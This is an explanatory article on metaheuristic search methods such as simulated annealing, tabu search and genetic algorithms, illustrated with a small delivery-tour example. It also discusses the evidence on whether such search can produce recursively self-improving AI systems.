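# Metaheuristic search and its limits as a route to self-improving intelligence

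## What a metaheuristic is, and what self-improvement would require

A metaheuristic is a general method of searching for good solutions to a problem that has too many candidate solutions to check one by one. Planners and engineers adapt these methods to vehicle routing, timetables, factory schedules and design. The best known are simulated annealing, tabu search and genetic algorithms. People use them to get a good solution in an acceptable time, with no guarantee that it is the best one.

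The candidate solutions in a metaheuristic search can be computer programs or the settings of a learning system, so researchers have asked whether such a search could make a system better at reasoning in general, or even at improving itself. "Improvement" can mean several different things, and a small delivery problem is enough to distinguish them.

### A delivery tour

A van leaves a depot, visits customers A, B, C and D in some order, and returns. The driving times below are in minutes and are the same in both directions.

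| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 5 | 10 | 22 | 18 |
| A | | 12 | 20 | 22 |
| B | | | 12 | 10 |
| C | | | | 5 |

The planner wants the order with the shortest total driving time, which is a small case of the travelling salesman problem. The search space is the set of all possible tours. The objective function, which researchers who work with evolutionary methods call fitness, gives each tour a number, here its total driving time. Each use of the function on one tour is an evaluation, and researchers usually measure the work a search does by counting evaluations. The representation is how the planner writes a tour down for the search, here as a string of letters such as A-B-C-D. Blum and Roli (2003), in *Metaheuristics in Combinatorial Optimization*, write such a problem as a pair (S, f), where S is the search space and f the objective function. Solving it means finding a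 solution s* in S with f(s*) ≤ f(s) for every s in S.

Most searches move through S by small changes. A standard change for tours, called 2-opt, removes two legs that share no endpoint and reconnects the pieces in the only other way that gives a tour. This reverses one stretch of the route. The tours reachable by one such change form the neighbourhood of the current tour.

Suppose the planner starts with A-B-C-D, which takes 52 minutes. Its five neighbours take 54, 54, 65, 65 and 86 minutes, so a planner who accepts only improvements stops there. The best tour, A-C-D-B, takes 50 minutes. A-B-C-D is a local optimum, which means it is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. Whether a tour is a local optimum depends on the neighbourhood as well as on the driving times. If the allowed change were instead to move one stop to another position, moving B to the end would cut the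 time from 52 minutes to 50 in a single step. Sörensen, Sevaux and Glover (2017), in *A History of Metaheuristics*, observe that a local optimum for one neighbourhood is usually not a local optimum for another.

With five locations, the planner could try every route. For n locations, including the depot, there are (n − 1)!/2 different round trips, which soon becomes too many for any computer to check. The last column below assumes a machine that checks a billion round trips a second.

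| Locations | Possible tours | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | an instant |
| 10 | 181,440 | under a thousandth of a second |
| 15 | about 44 billion | 44 seconds |
| 20 | about 6 × 10¹⁶ | about 2 years |
| 22 | about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | about 800 years |

A huge search space rules out checking every tour, but not much else. The best tour can be found without checking them one by one, so newspapers are wrong when they conclude from such figures that no computer can find the best route through even a couple of dozen cities. Between December 2024 and March 2025, William Cook, a mathematician at Waterloo, and three colleagues found a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that no shorter one exists. The number of possible tours in that case is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes, according to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998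 bars in South Korea*.

### Exact methods, heuristics and metaheuristics

The Korean tour came from a combination of exact and heuristic methods. An exact method is proven to find the best solution in finite time, although that time can grow exponentially with problem size. A heuristic is a procedure that tends to give good solutions but comes with no guarantee. For example, always driving to the nearest unvisited customer is a heuristic, and for the table above it gives A-B-D-C, which takes 54 minutes.

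Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University, who wrote the leading heuristic program for tours, received the Korean data on 10 December 2024 and had a good tour within an hour. The next day he merged 47 tours into one of 15,386,177 seconds, about 0.09% shorter than his first. Nearly all the rest of the work went into proving, with an exact method, that no better tour existed. The team relaxed the problem so that a solution could use a fraction of a road, which gave a lower bound that no real tour can beat. They then added rules and split the problem into cases until the bound equaled the time of Helsgaun's tour. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* records that this took about two more months and that the whole project used roughly 44 years of processor time.

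A metaheuristic is a strategy that guides a lower-level heuristic. The word comes from the American operations researcher Fred Glover, whose *Future Paths for Integer Programming and Links to Artificial Intelligence* (1986) called tabu search a "meta-heuristic" superimposed on another heuristic. The lower-level heuristic proposes improving moves, and the higher-level strategy keeps it from getting stuck at a local optimum, which Glover considered the crucial issue for heuristic methods. Other definitions followed, but Blum and Roli (2003) found none that was commonly accepted. *Metaheuristics* (Glover and Sörensen, 2015) gives the definition now in wide use: a "high-level problem-independent algorithmic framework" that supplies guidelines for building heuristic optimisation algorithms. People also use the word for a particular algorithm built on such a framework, such as a tabu search program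 for delivery vans.

The two uses are easy to confuse, and the difference matters for claims about generality. The rule "when no neighbour is better, accept a slightly worse one" applies equally well to van routes, timetables and circuit boards, but to turn it into a program, someone has to choose the representation, the allowed changes, the objective function and the settings. Glover and Sörensen count flexibility among the chief merits of metaheuristics, since the objective and constraints can take almost any form, but they add that good performance requires considerable adaptation to each problem.

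How much a metaheuristic must be adapted to a problem depends partly on what information the search gets. In black-box search, the only information about the problem is the value of each candidate evaluated so far. A black-box program for the van would submit A-B-C-D and receive the number 52, without having the table of driving times. Black-box search can therefore optimise things that people cannot write as a formula, such as the outcome of a simulation, but it is less efficient. According to *A survey on optimization metaheuristics*, almost all metaheuristics do without the gradient, the slope that shows which direction improves the objective. Sörensen and colleagues report that the black-box optimisers early enthusiasts hoped would always "just work" proved elusive, that methods which exploit the characteristics of the problem are almost always superior, and that an experienced designer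 remained necessary.

Any such search also has to divide its evaluations between refining the good candidates it has and exploring regions it has not tried. In the van problem, the 2-opt path from the 52-minute tour A-B-C-D to the 50-minute tour A-C-D-B passes through A-D-C-B, which takes 54 minutes. A search that only refines never accepts that worse tour, while one that accepts every change wanders without favoring better tours. Blum and Roli call these two activities intensification and diversification, and stress that the balance between them needs to shift as the search proceeds. Metaheuristics differ largely in how they balance the two. Simulated annealing accepts worse candidates less and less often as the run goes on, tabu search temporarily forbids the reversal of recent moves, and genetic algorithms combine parts of several candidates.

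### Better solutions, broader ability and recursive self-improvement

Going from 52 minutes to 50 gives the planner a better solution to one problem but does not change the search method. Comparing the two tours' times is enough to show the improvement. A lower bound also shows the most by which a tour could still be improved. For example, the University of Waterloo lists a tour of cities around the world, by Helsgaun, that is at most 0.0471% longer than the best possible, but even this result concerns only one set of cities.

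Suppose the planner wants the search program to get better at a whole family of problems, and so tries many settings on a hundred towns and keeps those that give the shortest tours. The program may now be better at delivery tours in general, or it may only suit those hundred towns. To find out, the planner needs a held-out test, which uses towns that played no part in choosing the settings. The old and new versions must also get the same number of evaluations per town, since otherwise the new one could do better just by using more computing. The gain must also last. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI agents, points out that keeping a revised piece of work doesn't lastingly improve the system unless something reusable in the system has also changed. Even then, the planner has evidence of improvement only on the kinds of problem tested,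 so success on unseen towns is no evidence of improvement at timetables, let alone at reasoning in general.

In that example a person did the tuning. Self-improvement means that a system changes itself to perform better, and recursive self-improvement means that the changes also make it better at making later improvements. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky later defined recursive self-improvement by a growing capacity to improve rather than by better performance on tasks. Some writers use the term more loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for instance, applies it to any process in which AI helps advance AI research and the resulting systems help advance it further. The narrower sense is more useful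 here because ordinary search plainly lacks the growing capacity to improve that it requires.

Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, set this out for robots, in a form that carries over to any learning system. Let x be everything the system uses to do its tasks, φ the procedure that improves x, and D the experience gathered so far. One round of learning, in slightly simplified notation, is

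x′ = U(x, D, φ).

In an ordinary metaheuristic φ stays fixed: the tours change and the rules of search do not. Recursion needs a second step,

φ′ = R(φ, x, D),

in which the system revises φ and uses the new version in later rounds. The second equation alone does not make the process any better, since a system can rewrite its improvement procedure and end up with a worse one. For that reason Han and colleagues grade the evidence separately. Showing that a system inherits and uses its own revised procedure earns one level, and showing that the revised procedure produces larger gains earns a higher one.

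A rising score cannot show that the procedure producing it has improved. A fixed procedure can keep finding better solutions for a long time, and an improved one may show smaller gains because the easy ones are gone. A fair comparison gives the old and new improvers the same starting system and equal resources, then measures on independent tests how good a system each produces. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that the failures used to test an improver must be new to it. Even if the new improver clearly wins, that shows only one round of self-improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a sequence of systems, each of which helps to produce the next and leaves it able to make comparable further improvements with less work, measured in computation rather than calendar time. Progress can take less calendar time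 merely because more machines and people join in.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one AI agent rewrote the code of another for eight days. The system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the best score on the selection tasks rose from 0.703 to 0.778. On four benchmarks not used for selection, the final agent matched or beat an agent that engineers had developed over two years, which is good evidence of broader ability. But the agent doing the rewriting was the engineers' own and stayed the same throughout the run. When the researchers replaced it with one of the discovered agents, that agent also produced accepted rewrites, but noise and the cost of repeating the runs kept them from establishing that it was any better at rewriting the code.

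Others have measured the ability to improve directly, with results that varied by system. *Hyperagents* (2026) scores an agent by how much better the agents it generates become. It tested the original Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system whose coding agents rewrite their own code, on grading olympiad-level mathematics. Agents that had already been through the system's self-improvement were no better at generating improved agents than the initial agent, and both scored about zero after 50 rounds. The paper's own version, DGM-H, can also revise the part that generates new agents. It got better at generating improved agents, and that gain carried over to other domains.

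### Three positions and four questions

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls bounded self-refinement an engineering success but finds that the open-ended, recursive kind is still limited in every measurable respect. People disagree about whether metaheuristic search can overcome those limits.

- Simulated evolution can produce general intelligence, given a rich enough search space and enough computing.
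- Metaheuristics only optimise within limits that people set when they choose the representation, the allowed changes and the objective function.
- Search becomes a route to self-improvement once a large language model, trained on a great deal of human knowledge, proposes the changes.

These positions part on four questions:

- **Generality:** can one search method do well on every kind of problem?
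- **Cost:** how many evaluations would it take to find a better reasoner?
- **What is scored:** does any objective function measure better reasoning, as opposed to better marks on a particular test?
- **Compounding:** does each gain make the next one easier to get?

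## Searching with one solution: simulated annealing, tabu search and local search

The simplest metaheuristics keep one candidate and change it a little at a time. *A survey on optimization metaheuristics* calls them trajectory methods, because a run traces a path through the search space. They all build on hill climbing and differ mainly in how they escape a local optimum.

### Hill climbing

Hill climbing, which many writers call local search or iterative improvement, starts from a candidate solution and repeatedly moves to a better neighbour until no neighbour is better. When the aim is to minimise something, such as driving time, the "climb" goes downwards.

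Suppose the delivery van's planner starts with C-B-A-D, which takes 86 minutes, and always makes the best 2-opt change. The neighbouring tours take 52, 71, 71, 82 and 82 minutes, so the planner moves to the 52-minute tour, A-B-C-D. It stops there because that tour is a local optimum, although the best tour is two minutes shorter.

The usual remedy is to run hill climbing again from other starting points and keep the best result. This works well for the van, because ten of its twelve tours lead to the 50-minute tour and only C-B-A-D and A-B-C-D itself end at 52 minutes. But large problems usually have very many local optima, most of them mediocre, and each restart discards whatever was good about the last solution.

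### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing leaves it partly to chance whether the search accepts a worse candidate. It works as follows:

1. Pick a neighbour of the current candidate at random and evaluate it.
2. If it is at least as good, move to it.
3. If it is worse by an amount d, move to it with probability exp(−d/T). Otherwise stay put.
4. After a set number of trials, lower T, and continue until the search has practically stopped moving.

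T is called the temperature and has the same units as the objective, here minutes. To apply the third rule, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and makes the move if the number is below exp(−d/T). Calculating d takes little computation for tours, since reversing a stretch of the route changes only two legs.

| Temperature T | Chance of accepting a tour 2 minutes worse | Chance of accepting a tour 10 minutes worse |
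|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.00005 |

At T = 20 the search moves almost freely between tours. At T = 1 it accepts a 10-minute loss only about once in 22,000 proposals, but it still accepts a 2-minute loss about one time in seven. This allows it to move from A-B-C-D to a 54-minute tour and from there to the best one.

The acceptance rule comes from statistical physics. In *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines*, Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues (1953) wanted to calculate the average properties of a substance made of many interacting molecules. Their method moves one particle slightly at random and calculates the change in energy, ΔE. It keeps every move that lowers the energy. If a move raises the energy, the method keeps it with probability exp(−ΔE/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. They proved that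 after many moves an arrangement with energy E turns up with a frequency proportional to exp(−E/kT), so low-energy arrangements dominate when T is low. They kept the temperature fixed and were not trying to optimise anything. Their first results did not need the exponential rule, because they simulated 224 rigid particles that could not overlap. Any move that caused an overlap was rejected, and all other moves left the energy unchanged.

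Thirty years later, Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, replaced the energy with an objective function and lowered the temperature during the run. The name comes from the way people grow a crystal from a melt, by cooling it slowly and spending a long time near the freezing point. A melt that cools too fast becomes a crystal full of defects, or a glass. Hill climbing corresponds to cooling the material to zero temperature at once.

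Kirkpatrick and Gelatt worked at IBM, and their main examples came from computer design. In one, they divided the roughly 5,000 logic gates of a microprocessor between two chips. Each signal between the chips needs a pin on both, so they wanted few crossings and about the same number of gates on each chip. A random division needed about 3,000 pins per chip. They started at a temperature of 10, where the search accepted nearly every move, and multiplied the temperature by 0.9 at each stage. A stage normally lasted until the search had accepted ten moves per gate. The final division needed 353 pins on one chip and 321 on the other. Several runs that accepted only improvements ended with about 700 pins per chip.

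That comparison favours annealing, since a slow run uses many more evaluations than a quick descent. However, Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis report in *Simulated Annealing* that annealing also consistently beat repeated hill climbing on tours. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also compared annealing with human work by rearranging 98 chips on a module of an IBM computer. In 12 minutes of computing, they cut the original layout's estimated wire length by about 10% and its worst congestion by about 30%.

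Annealing can escape local optima, but they thought its more important advantage was that it settles the large features of a solution before the small ones. They showed this with a tour of 400 cities clustered in nine regions. By T = 0.8 the tour made as few long trips between regions as possible, although the arrangement of those trips kept changing until about T = 0.4. Below that, only the order of cities within each region changed. The program had been given no information about the regions. The large features settled first because a bad long trip lengthens the tour much more than a bad short one, so the search stops accepting it at a higher temperature.

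Vladimír Černý, a physicist in Bratislava, arrived at the same method independently. Cerny (1985), in *Thermodynamical Approach to the Traveling Salesman Problem*, placed 100 cities evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that the best tour follows the circle and has length 6.28. The program started from a random tour of length 150.9, and after 25,000 trials it had found the best of about 5 × 10¹⁵⁵ possible tours.

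Because the circle is a special case, Černý repeated the test after giving each city a random number and adding the numbers of both cities to the distance between them. The program again found the best tour, after about 40,000 trials. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because every tour enters and leaves each city once, so the change lengthens all tours by the same amount, and annealing depends only on differences between tours. Černý also arranged the cities in a rectangular grid, which probably gives a fairer picture of the method. After 50,000 trials, the program found a tour of length 103.3, when the best possible was 100.

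### Hajek's theorem and why it helps little in practice

If the cooling is slow enough, simulated annealing is certain in the long run to find a best solution. Bruce Hajek established in 1988 exactly how slow that is. The theorem, in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, covers the schedule

T_k = c / log(1 + k),

where k counts the steps and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the allowed moves can lead from any candidate to any other, and back. Then the probability that the current candidate is a best one tends to 1 as k grows if, and only if, c is at least the depth of the deepest trap. A trap is a local optimum that is not the best overall, and its depth is the smallest rise that the search has to accept to get from there to something better. The van problem has only one trap, A-B-C-D at 52 minutes. The way out goes through a 54-minute tour, so the depth is 2, and any c of 2 or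 more will do.

Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis give an informal argument for why the logarithm appears. At step k, the chance of escaping from a trap of depth D is roughly exp(−D/T_k). With Hajek's schedule this equals

(1 + k)^(−D/c).

If c is at least D, these chances add up to infinity over an endless run, so the search will always escape again, however late it is. If c is smaller than D, their sum is finite, and the search can get stuck for good.

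The difficulty is that a logarithm grows extremely slowly. Reaching temperature T takes about exp(c/T) steps, which for c = 10 gives these figures:

| Temperature | Steps needed to reach it |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 150 |
| 1 | about 22,000 |
| 0.5 | about 490 million |
| 0.25 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

Even at T = 0.5 the search hasn't settled, because it still accepts a tour one minute worse about one time in seven. A computer could instead use 490 million evaluations to check every tour of 13 locations twice. Cooling to 0.25 would take more than seven years at a billion steps a second. The planner also has to choose c without knowing how deep the deepest trap is.

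Bounds on the speed of convergence do not make the guarantee useful in practice. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis consider the probability that a run of t steps never visits a best solution. Under Hajek's schedule, the proven upper bound on this probability shrinks like a power of 1/t. With a fixed temperature, the proven bound shrinks exponentially, even at infinite temperature, where the search accepts every move and ignores the objective. Judged by these bounds alone, a random walk would be better than annealing. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis conclude that such results are largely irrelevant to practice, because the constants involved are often larger than the number of candidates, and that the analysis cannot even show annealing to be better than checking every candidate.

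A useful theorem would show how the running time grows with the size of the problem, but hardly any such theorems existed in the early 1990s. Researchers had rigorously analysed annealing on only one non-trivial combinatorial problem, maximum matching, which means pairing off as many points in a network as possible using only the existing links. If no point has more than a fixed number of links, annealing's expected running time grows no faster than the fifth power of the number of points, though other known methods are faster. Without that limit on links, no version of annealing solves the problem in polynomial time.

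In practice, people cool much faster than the theorem allows and so lose its guarantee. They usually multiply the temperature by a constant at each stage. A factor of 0.9 takes T from 10 to below 0.5 in 29 stages. The choice of schedule still matters. In one comparison that Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis cite, the quality of solutions to the same kind of partition problem differed by as much as 10% across three schedules.

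### Tabu search

Annealing leaves a local optimum by chance and keeps no record of where it has been. Tabu search, which Glover (1989) describes in *Tabu Search*, relies on memory instead. At each step it moves to the best neighbour it is allowed to visit, even if that neighbour is worse than the current candidate, so a local optimum doesn't stop it. It separately records the best solution found so far.

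Without memory, this rule would soon make the search repeat the same tours. Suppose the van's planner has reached the 50-minute tour A-C-D-B without knowing that it is the best. The best neighbours take 54 minutes, so the search moves to one of them. The best neighbour of that tour is A-C-D-B, so the search would alternate between the two for ever. Tabu search prevents this by forbidding, for a certain number of steps, any move that would undo a recent one. The tabu list records the forbidden moves, and a move's tenure is the number of steps it stays on the list.

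The tabu list rarely contains whole solutions, since storing them and comparing each new candidate with them would take a lot of memory and computation. It usually records some feature of the last few moves, and the designer decides which moves to forbid based on it. Gendreau's *An Introduction to Tabu Search* gives the example of a customer who has just been moved from one van's route to another's. The search could forbid moving the customer straight back, but then the customer might return by way of a third route. It could instead forbid any return to the old route, or any move of that customer for a while. Stricter rules prevent more cycles but also exclude more good moves.

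A rule of this kind can also block solutions the search has never seen, so nearly all versions include an exception, called an aspiration criterion. It allows a forbidden move if the move leads to a better solution than any found so far, since such a solution cannot be an old one. Suppose the planner's rule is that a newly added leg may not be removed on the next step. The search goes from A-B-C-D, at 52 minutes, to A-D-C-B, at 54, which adds the leg from A to D. Moving next to A-C-D-B would remove that leg, which the rule forbids. But A-C-D-B takes 50 minutes and the best route so far takes 52, so the exception allows the move.

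If the tenure is too short, the search falls back into the local optimum it has just left, and if it is too long, few moves remain. Glover found that a fairly stable range of values both prevented cycling and gave very good solutions, and left the explanation as a challenge for later research. A fixed tenure cannot always prevent cycling, so some versions vary it during the run or draw it at random. Many also keep a longer memory, for example of how often each leg has appeared in the tour, and use it to return to promising features or to push the search into regions it has rarely visited.

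### Kicks, changes of neighbourhood and partial rebuilding

Three other common methods keep hill climbing as it is and change what happens when it stops.

Iterated local search gives the local optimum a kick, a random change larger than the usual small move, and restarts hill climbing from the result. If the new local optimum is better, the search continues from there; otherwise it normally returns to the old one and tries another kick. For example, a kick that replaces all five legs of A-B-C-D gives B-D-A-C, which takes 84 minutes, and the best 2-opt change from there gives the 50-minute tour. On a tour with hundreds of stops, a kick should leave most of the route unchanged. Hill climbing undoes a kick that is too small, and a kick that is too large amounts to a random restart. A common kick for tours replaces four legs in a pattern that 2-opt cannot easily reverse. Some versions use the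 annealing rule to decide whether to accept a worse local optimum, so the search becomes an annealing run that visits only local optima.

Variable neighbourhood search works through a list of kinds of move. When 2-opt can no longer improve the tour, the search tries another kind, such as the single-stop move that takes A-B-C-D straight to the best tour, and then goes back to 2-opt. A tour can be a local optimum for every kind of move, so the usual form of the method also makes random jumps. It picks a tour at random from a small neighbourhood of the current one and runs a local search from there. If that brings no improvement, it picks from a larger neighbourhood, and after any improvement it returns to the smallest.

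In large neighbourhood search, the program removes part of the solution and rebuilds it. With a route of 200 stops, it might take out 15, leave the rest in place, and use a heuristic or an exact method to look for the best way to put the 15 back. There are more than 10²² ways to choose the 15 stops, so the program tries one set at a time rather than listing every neighbour. The search can escape local optima that would take many small moves to leave, because the stops can change places together without passing through the worse tours in between. However, each step takes more computation, and the method depends on a good procedure for rebuilding.

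### What stays fixed during a run

Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered their results an intriguing instance of artificial intelligence, in which the computer had found a good design "almost uninstructed". But people still had to supply the representation, the moves, the objective function and the cooling schedule. They suggested that the schedule can be found by trial and error, but that finding effective moves and deciding what belongs in the objective take insight into the problem. People must supply much the same for the other methods, with a tabu rule, a kick or a list of neighbourhoods in place of the schedule. Gendreau considers the choice of search space and neighbourhood by far the most critical step in designing a tabu search.

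These choices can matter more than the search itself. When Černý replaced the reversal of a stretch of the route with an exchange of two cities, the program no longer found the best tour around the circle and ended in a local optimum. Exchanges can produce every possible tour, but to undo a loop in the route, the search might have to pass through many longer tours in a row, which is very unlikely at a low temperature. Černý noticed the problem, worked out the cause and chose the better move. In the microprocessor example, the researchers reduced the pin counts to 271 and 183 by changing the objective so that it no longer penalised a difference of fewer than 100 gates between the chips. Annealing could not have made that change, because it only searches for better values of the objective it is given.

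A run changes more than the current solution. The temperature falls, the tabu list fills up, and variable neighbourhood search switches between kinds of move. These changes all follow rules that someone wrote beforehand, and the run does not change those rules. The basic versions of these methods also carry nothing over to the next problem. A tabu search that has run for a week on one city's deliveries starts on the next city's with an empty list.

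## Searching with a population: genetic algorithms, genetic programming and evolution strategies

Population-based metaheuristics keep many candidates at once and make new ones by changing or combining them, using rules called variation operators. The best-known family is genetic algorithms, which John Holland and his students at the University of Michigan developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Holland wanted to understand how adaptation happens in nature and to bring its mechanisms into computers (Mitchell, *Genetic Algorithms*, 1995).

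### One generation of a genetic algorithm

The simplest genetic algorithms represent each candidate as a string of bits, whose meaning depends on the problem. For example, Robert Axelrod used one to search for strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. The previous three rounds can go in 64 ways, so each strategy had 64 bits to record its move after each of them, and six more to supply an imaginary history for the first moves.

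In a small example, a program searches for the string of eight bits with the highest fitness, where fitness is the number of 1s. The best string is 11111111, but the program receives only the fitness values. It starts with four random strings, although a real run would use far more.

| | String | Fitness | Chance of selection per draw | Times drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11010010 | 4 | 33% | 1 |
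| 2 | 01101110 | 5 | 42% | 2 |
| 3 | 00010001 | 2 | 17% | 1 |
| 4 | 10000000 | 1 | 8% | 0 |

1. **Scoring.** The program evaluates each string. The mean fitness is 3.
2. **Selection.** It draws four parents, each time with probability proportional to fitness. The same string can come up more than once. The last column gives one possible outcome.
3. **Crossover.** It pairs the parents and, with a probability such as 0.7, cuts both at the same random point and swaps the ends. Strings 1 and 2, cut after the fourth bit, give 11011110 and 01100010. Suppose the other pair, strings 2 and 3, goes through uncut.
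4. **Mutation.** It flips each bit with a small probability, such as 0.01. Suppose this changes the copy of string 3 to 00110001.
5. **Replacement.** The four new strings, with fitness 6, 3, 5 and 3, replace the old ones. The mean is now 4.25.

Mitchell gives 50 to 500 or more such generations as a typical run.

Selection accounts for most of the rise in the mean, since the four parents already average four 1s, but it only copies existing strings. Crossover redistributes the 1s between the two strings in a pair without changing their total. Here it turned strings with four and five 1s into strings with six and three, and the next round of selection will favour the string with six.

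Mutation matters mainly because selection can permanently remove a bit value from the population. In the first population, only string 3 ends in a 1. The chance that none of the four draws picks it is (5/6)⁴, or 48%. Every parent would then end in 0, and crossover alone could never produce 11111111. When the strings become alike in this way before the search has found a good solution, the population has converged prematurely. Whitley (1994), in *A genetic algorithm tutorial*, notes that small populations are especially prone to this. Larger populations, weaker selection and more mutation all help, but they also slow the search.

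Selection can also become too weak. Late in a run, the best string might score 101 and the worst 100, so selection in proportion to fitness barely distinguishes them. The usual remedies are to subtract the worst score from all the scores, or to select by rank.

Crossover also has to suit the representation. If a program cuts the delivery tours A-B-C-D and D-A-B-C after the second stop and swaps the ends, one child is A-B-B-C, which visits B twice and never reaches D. A crossover designed for tours could instead keep A-B from the first parent and add the missing stops in the second parent's order. That gives A-B-D-C, a valid tour that takes 54 minutes.

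### The schema theorem and building blocks

Holland explained why genetic algorithms work in terms of schemas, which are templates that fix some bits and leave the others open. If # marks an open position, 11###### matches every eight-bit string that starts with two 1s. Each eight-bit string matches 256 schemas, so evaluating it gives a little evidence about all of them. Holland called this implicit parallelism.

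The schema theorem, which Holland published in 1975, gives a lower bound on the share of the next population that can be expected to match a schema H. In a slightly simplified form it is

P(H, t+1) ≥ P(H, t) · [f(H, t) / f̄(t)] · [1 − p_c · Δ(H)/(L − 1)] · (1 − p_m)^o(H).

P(H, t) is the share of strings that match H in generation t, f(H, t) is their mean fitness, and f̄(t) is the mean fitness of the whole population. L is the length of a string, and p_c and p_m are the probabilities of crossover and mutation. The order o(H) is the number of fixed bits, and the defining length Δ(H) is the distance from the first fixed bit to the last. The first bracket gives the effect of selection. The second allows for the risk that crossover cuts between the fixed bits, and the last factor allows for the risk that mutation flips one of them.

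In the example, only string 1 matches 11######. It makes up a quarter of the population and has fitness 4 against a mean of 3. The fixed bits are adjacent, so the bound is 0.25 × 4/3 × 0.9 × 0.98, or about 29%. String 1 is also the only match for 1#####1#, but crossover is much more likely to separate its fixed bits, so the bound is 13%. Short schemas with few fixed bits and above-average fitness should therefore spread exponentially while their advantage lasts.

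The building-block hypothesis goes further than the theorem, holding that crossover joins such short, fit schemas into longer, fitter ones and that this is why genetic algorithms work well. The theorem does not imply this. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) point out in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* that the theorem leaves out how new schemas arise and includes crossover only as something that slows the spread of good ones. Altenberg argues in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* that the theorem has no implications for how well a genetic algorithm performs. Altenberg thinks people who read it as an explanation of performance were silently assuming that fit parents tend to have fit offspring, which depends on the problem and the variation operators.

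### The Royal Road experiments

Mitchell, Forrest and Holland built a problem on which the building-block hypothesis ought to hold. Each candidate solution is a string of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block filled with 1s earns 8 points. Each quarter of the string filled with 1s earns another 16, each half another 32 and the whole string another 64, so the best string scores 256. Crossover should be able to join finished blocks from different parents, but a hill climber that flips single bits should do badly because an unfinished block earns nothing.

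The first results matched expectations. In 50 runs with a population of 128, the genetic algorithm needed 590 generations on average with crossover and 1,022 without it. A hill climber never found the best string in the equivalent of 2,000 generations. But when the researchers removed the rewards for quarters and halves, which they had expected to act as stepping stones, the genetic algorithm needed only 427 generations.

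They then compared more methods on a simpler version, R1, which rewards only the eight blocks. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, report these results from 200 runs:

| Method | Mean evaluations to find the best string |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | never found within 256,000 |
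| Next-ascent hill climbing | never found within 256,000 |

One hill climber was ten times faster than the genetic algorithm, and the other two failed completely. The difference lies in how they treat changes that leave fitness the same. Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, explain that the two unsuccessful methods move only when fitness rises. A single flip completes a block only if seven of its bits are already 1, so these methods soon run out of improvements and restart from a new random string. The successful method, random-mutation hill climbing, flips one random bit and keeps the result if fitness is equal or higher, so unfinished blocks can change freely until they happen to fill with 1s. A flip that damages a finished block lowers fitness and is undone.

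The genetic algorithm was slow largely because of what the researchers call hitchhiking. When a string acquires a new block, its fitness jumps and its copies soon fill the population. The copies also carry the string's 0s from elsewhere, especially those close to the finished block, and these displace useful bits in other strings. The search then has to find those bits again. Hitchhiking also explains why the stepping stones did harm, since a larger reward makes one string's descendants take over faster.

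The researchers also worked out how fast each approach could be. Random-mutation hill climbing needs about 301 evaluations to fill one isolated block of eight. Later blocks take longer, because more and more flips fall inside blocks that are already finished. With N blocks the expected total is

301 × N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N),

which for eight blocks is 6,549, close to the measured figure. For comparison they imagined an idealised genetic algorithm that draws a fresh random string each time and saves every new block it contains. Because each string tests all the blocks at once, this needs only about

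2⁸ × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)

evaluations, or some 700 for R1. No one could use such a program in practice, since the programmer would have to tell it in advance which blocks to save. It does show how far the real algorithm was from the behaviour that the hypothesis describes, as that took almost 90 times as many evaluations.

They used this analysis to design a problem, R4, on which a genetic algorithm did better than random-mutation hill climbing. R4 has 128 bits and gives the same small reward for each new level of combination, so that no early success takes over the population. In 37 runs, the genetic algorithm joined pairs of blocks and then groups of four much faster than hill climbing, and it reached groups of four about twice as often. Neither method reached groups of eight within a million evaluations.

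Crossover can therefore help, but separable blocks don't guarantee that it will. The choice of rival algorithm also matters a great deal, since the results would have looked like a clear success for genetic algorithms if the researchers had stopped after the first hill climber. The building-block hypothesis was still controversial when Belding published *Potholes on the Royal Road* (2001). Later theory has given crossover a firmer basis in simple cases. *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* (2014) considers a mutation that completes one block and destroys another. Fitness stays the same, so parent and child can both remain in the population, and crossover can then combine the completed blocks from each.

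### Genetic programming

Genetic programming applies the same cycle to computer programs. The search scores each program by running it on test cases and measuring its errors. John Koza registered a patent on the method in 1988 and published it in 1992, according to *A survey on optimization metaheuristics*.

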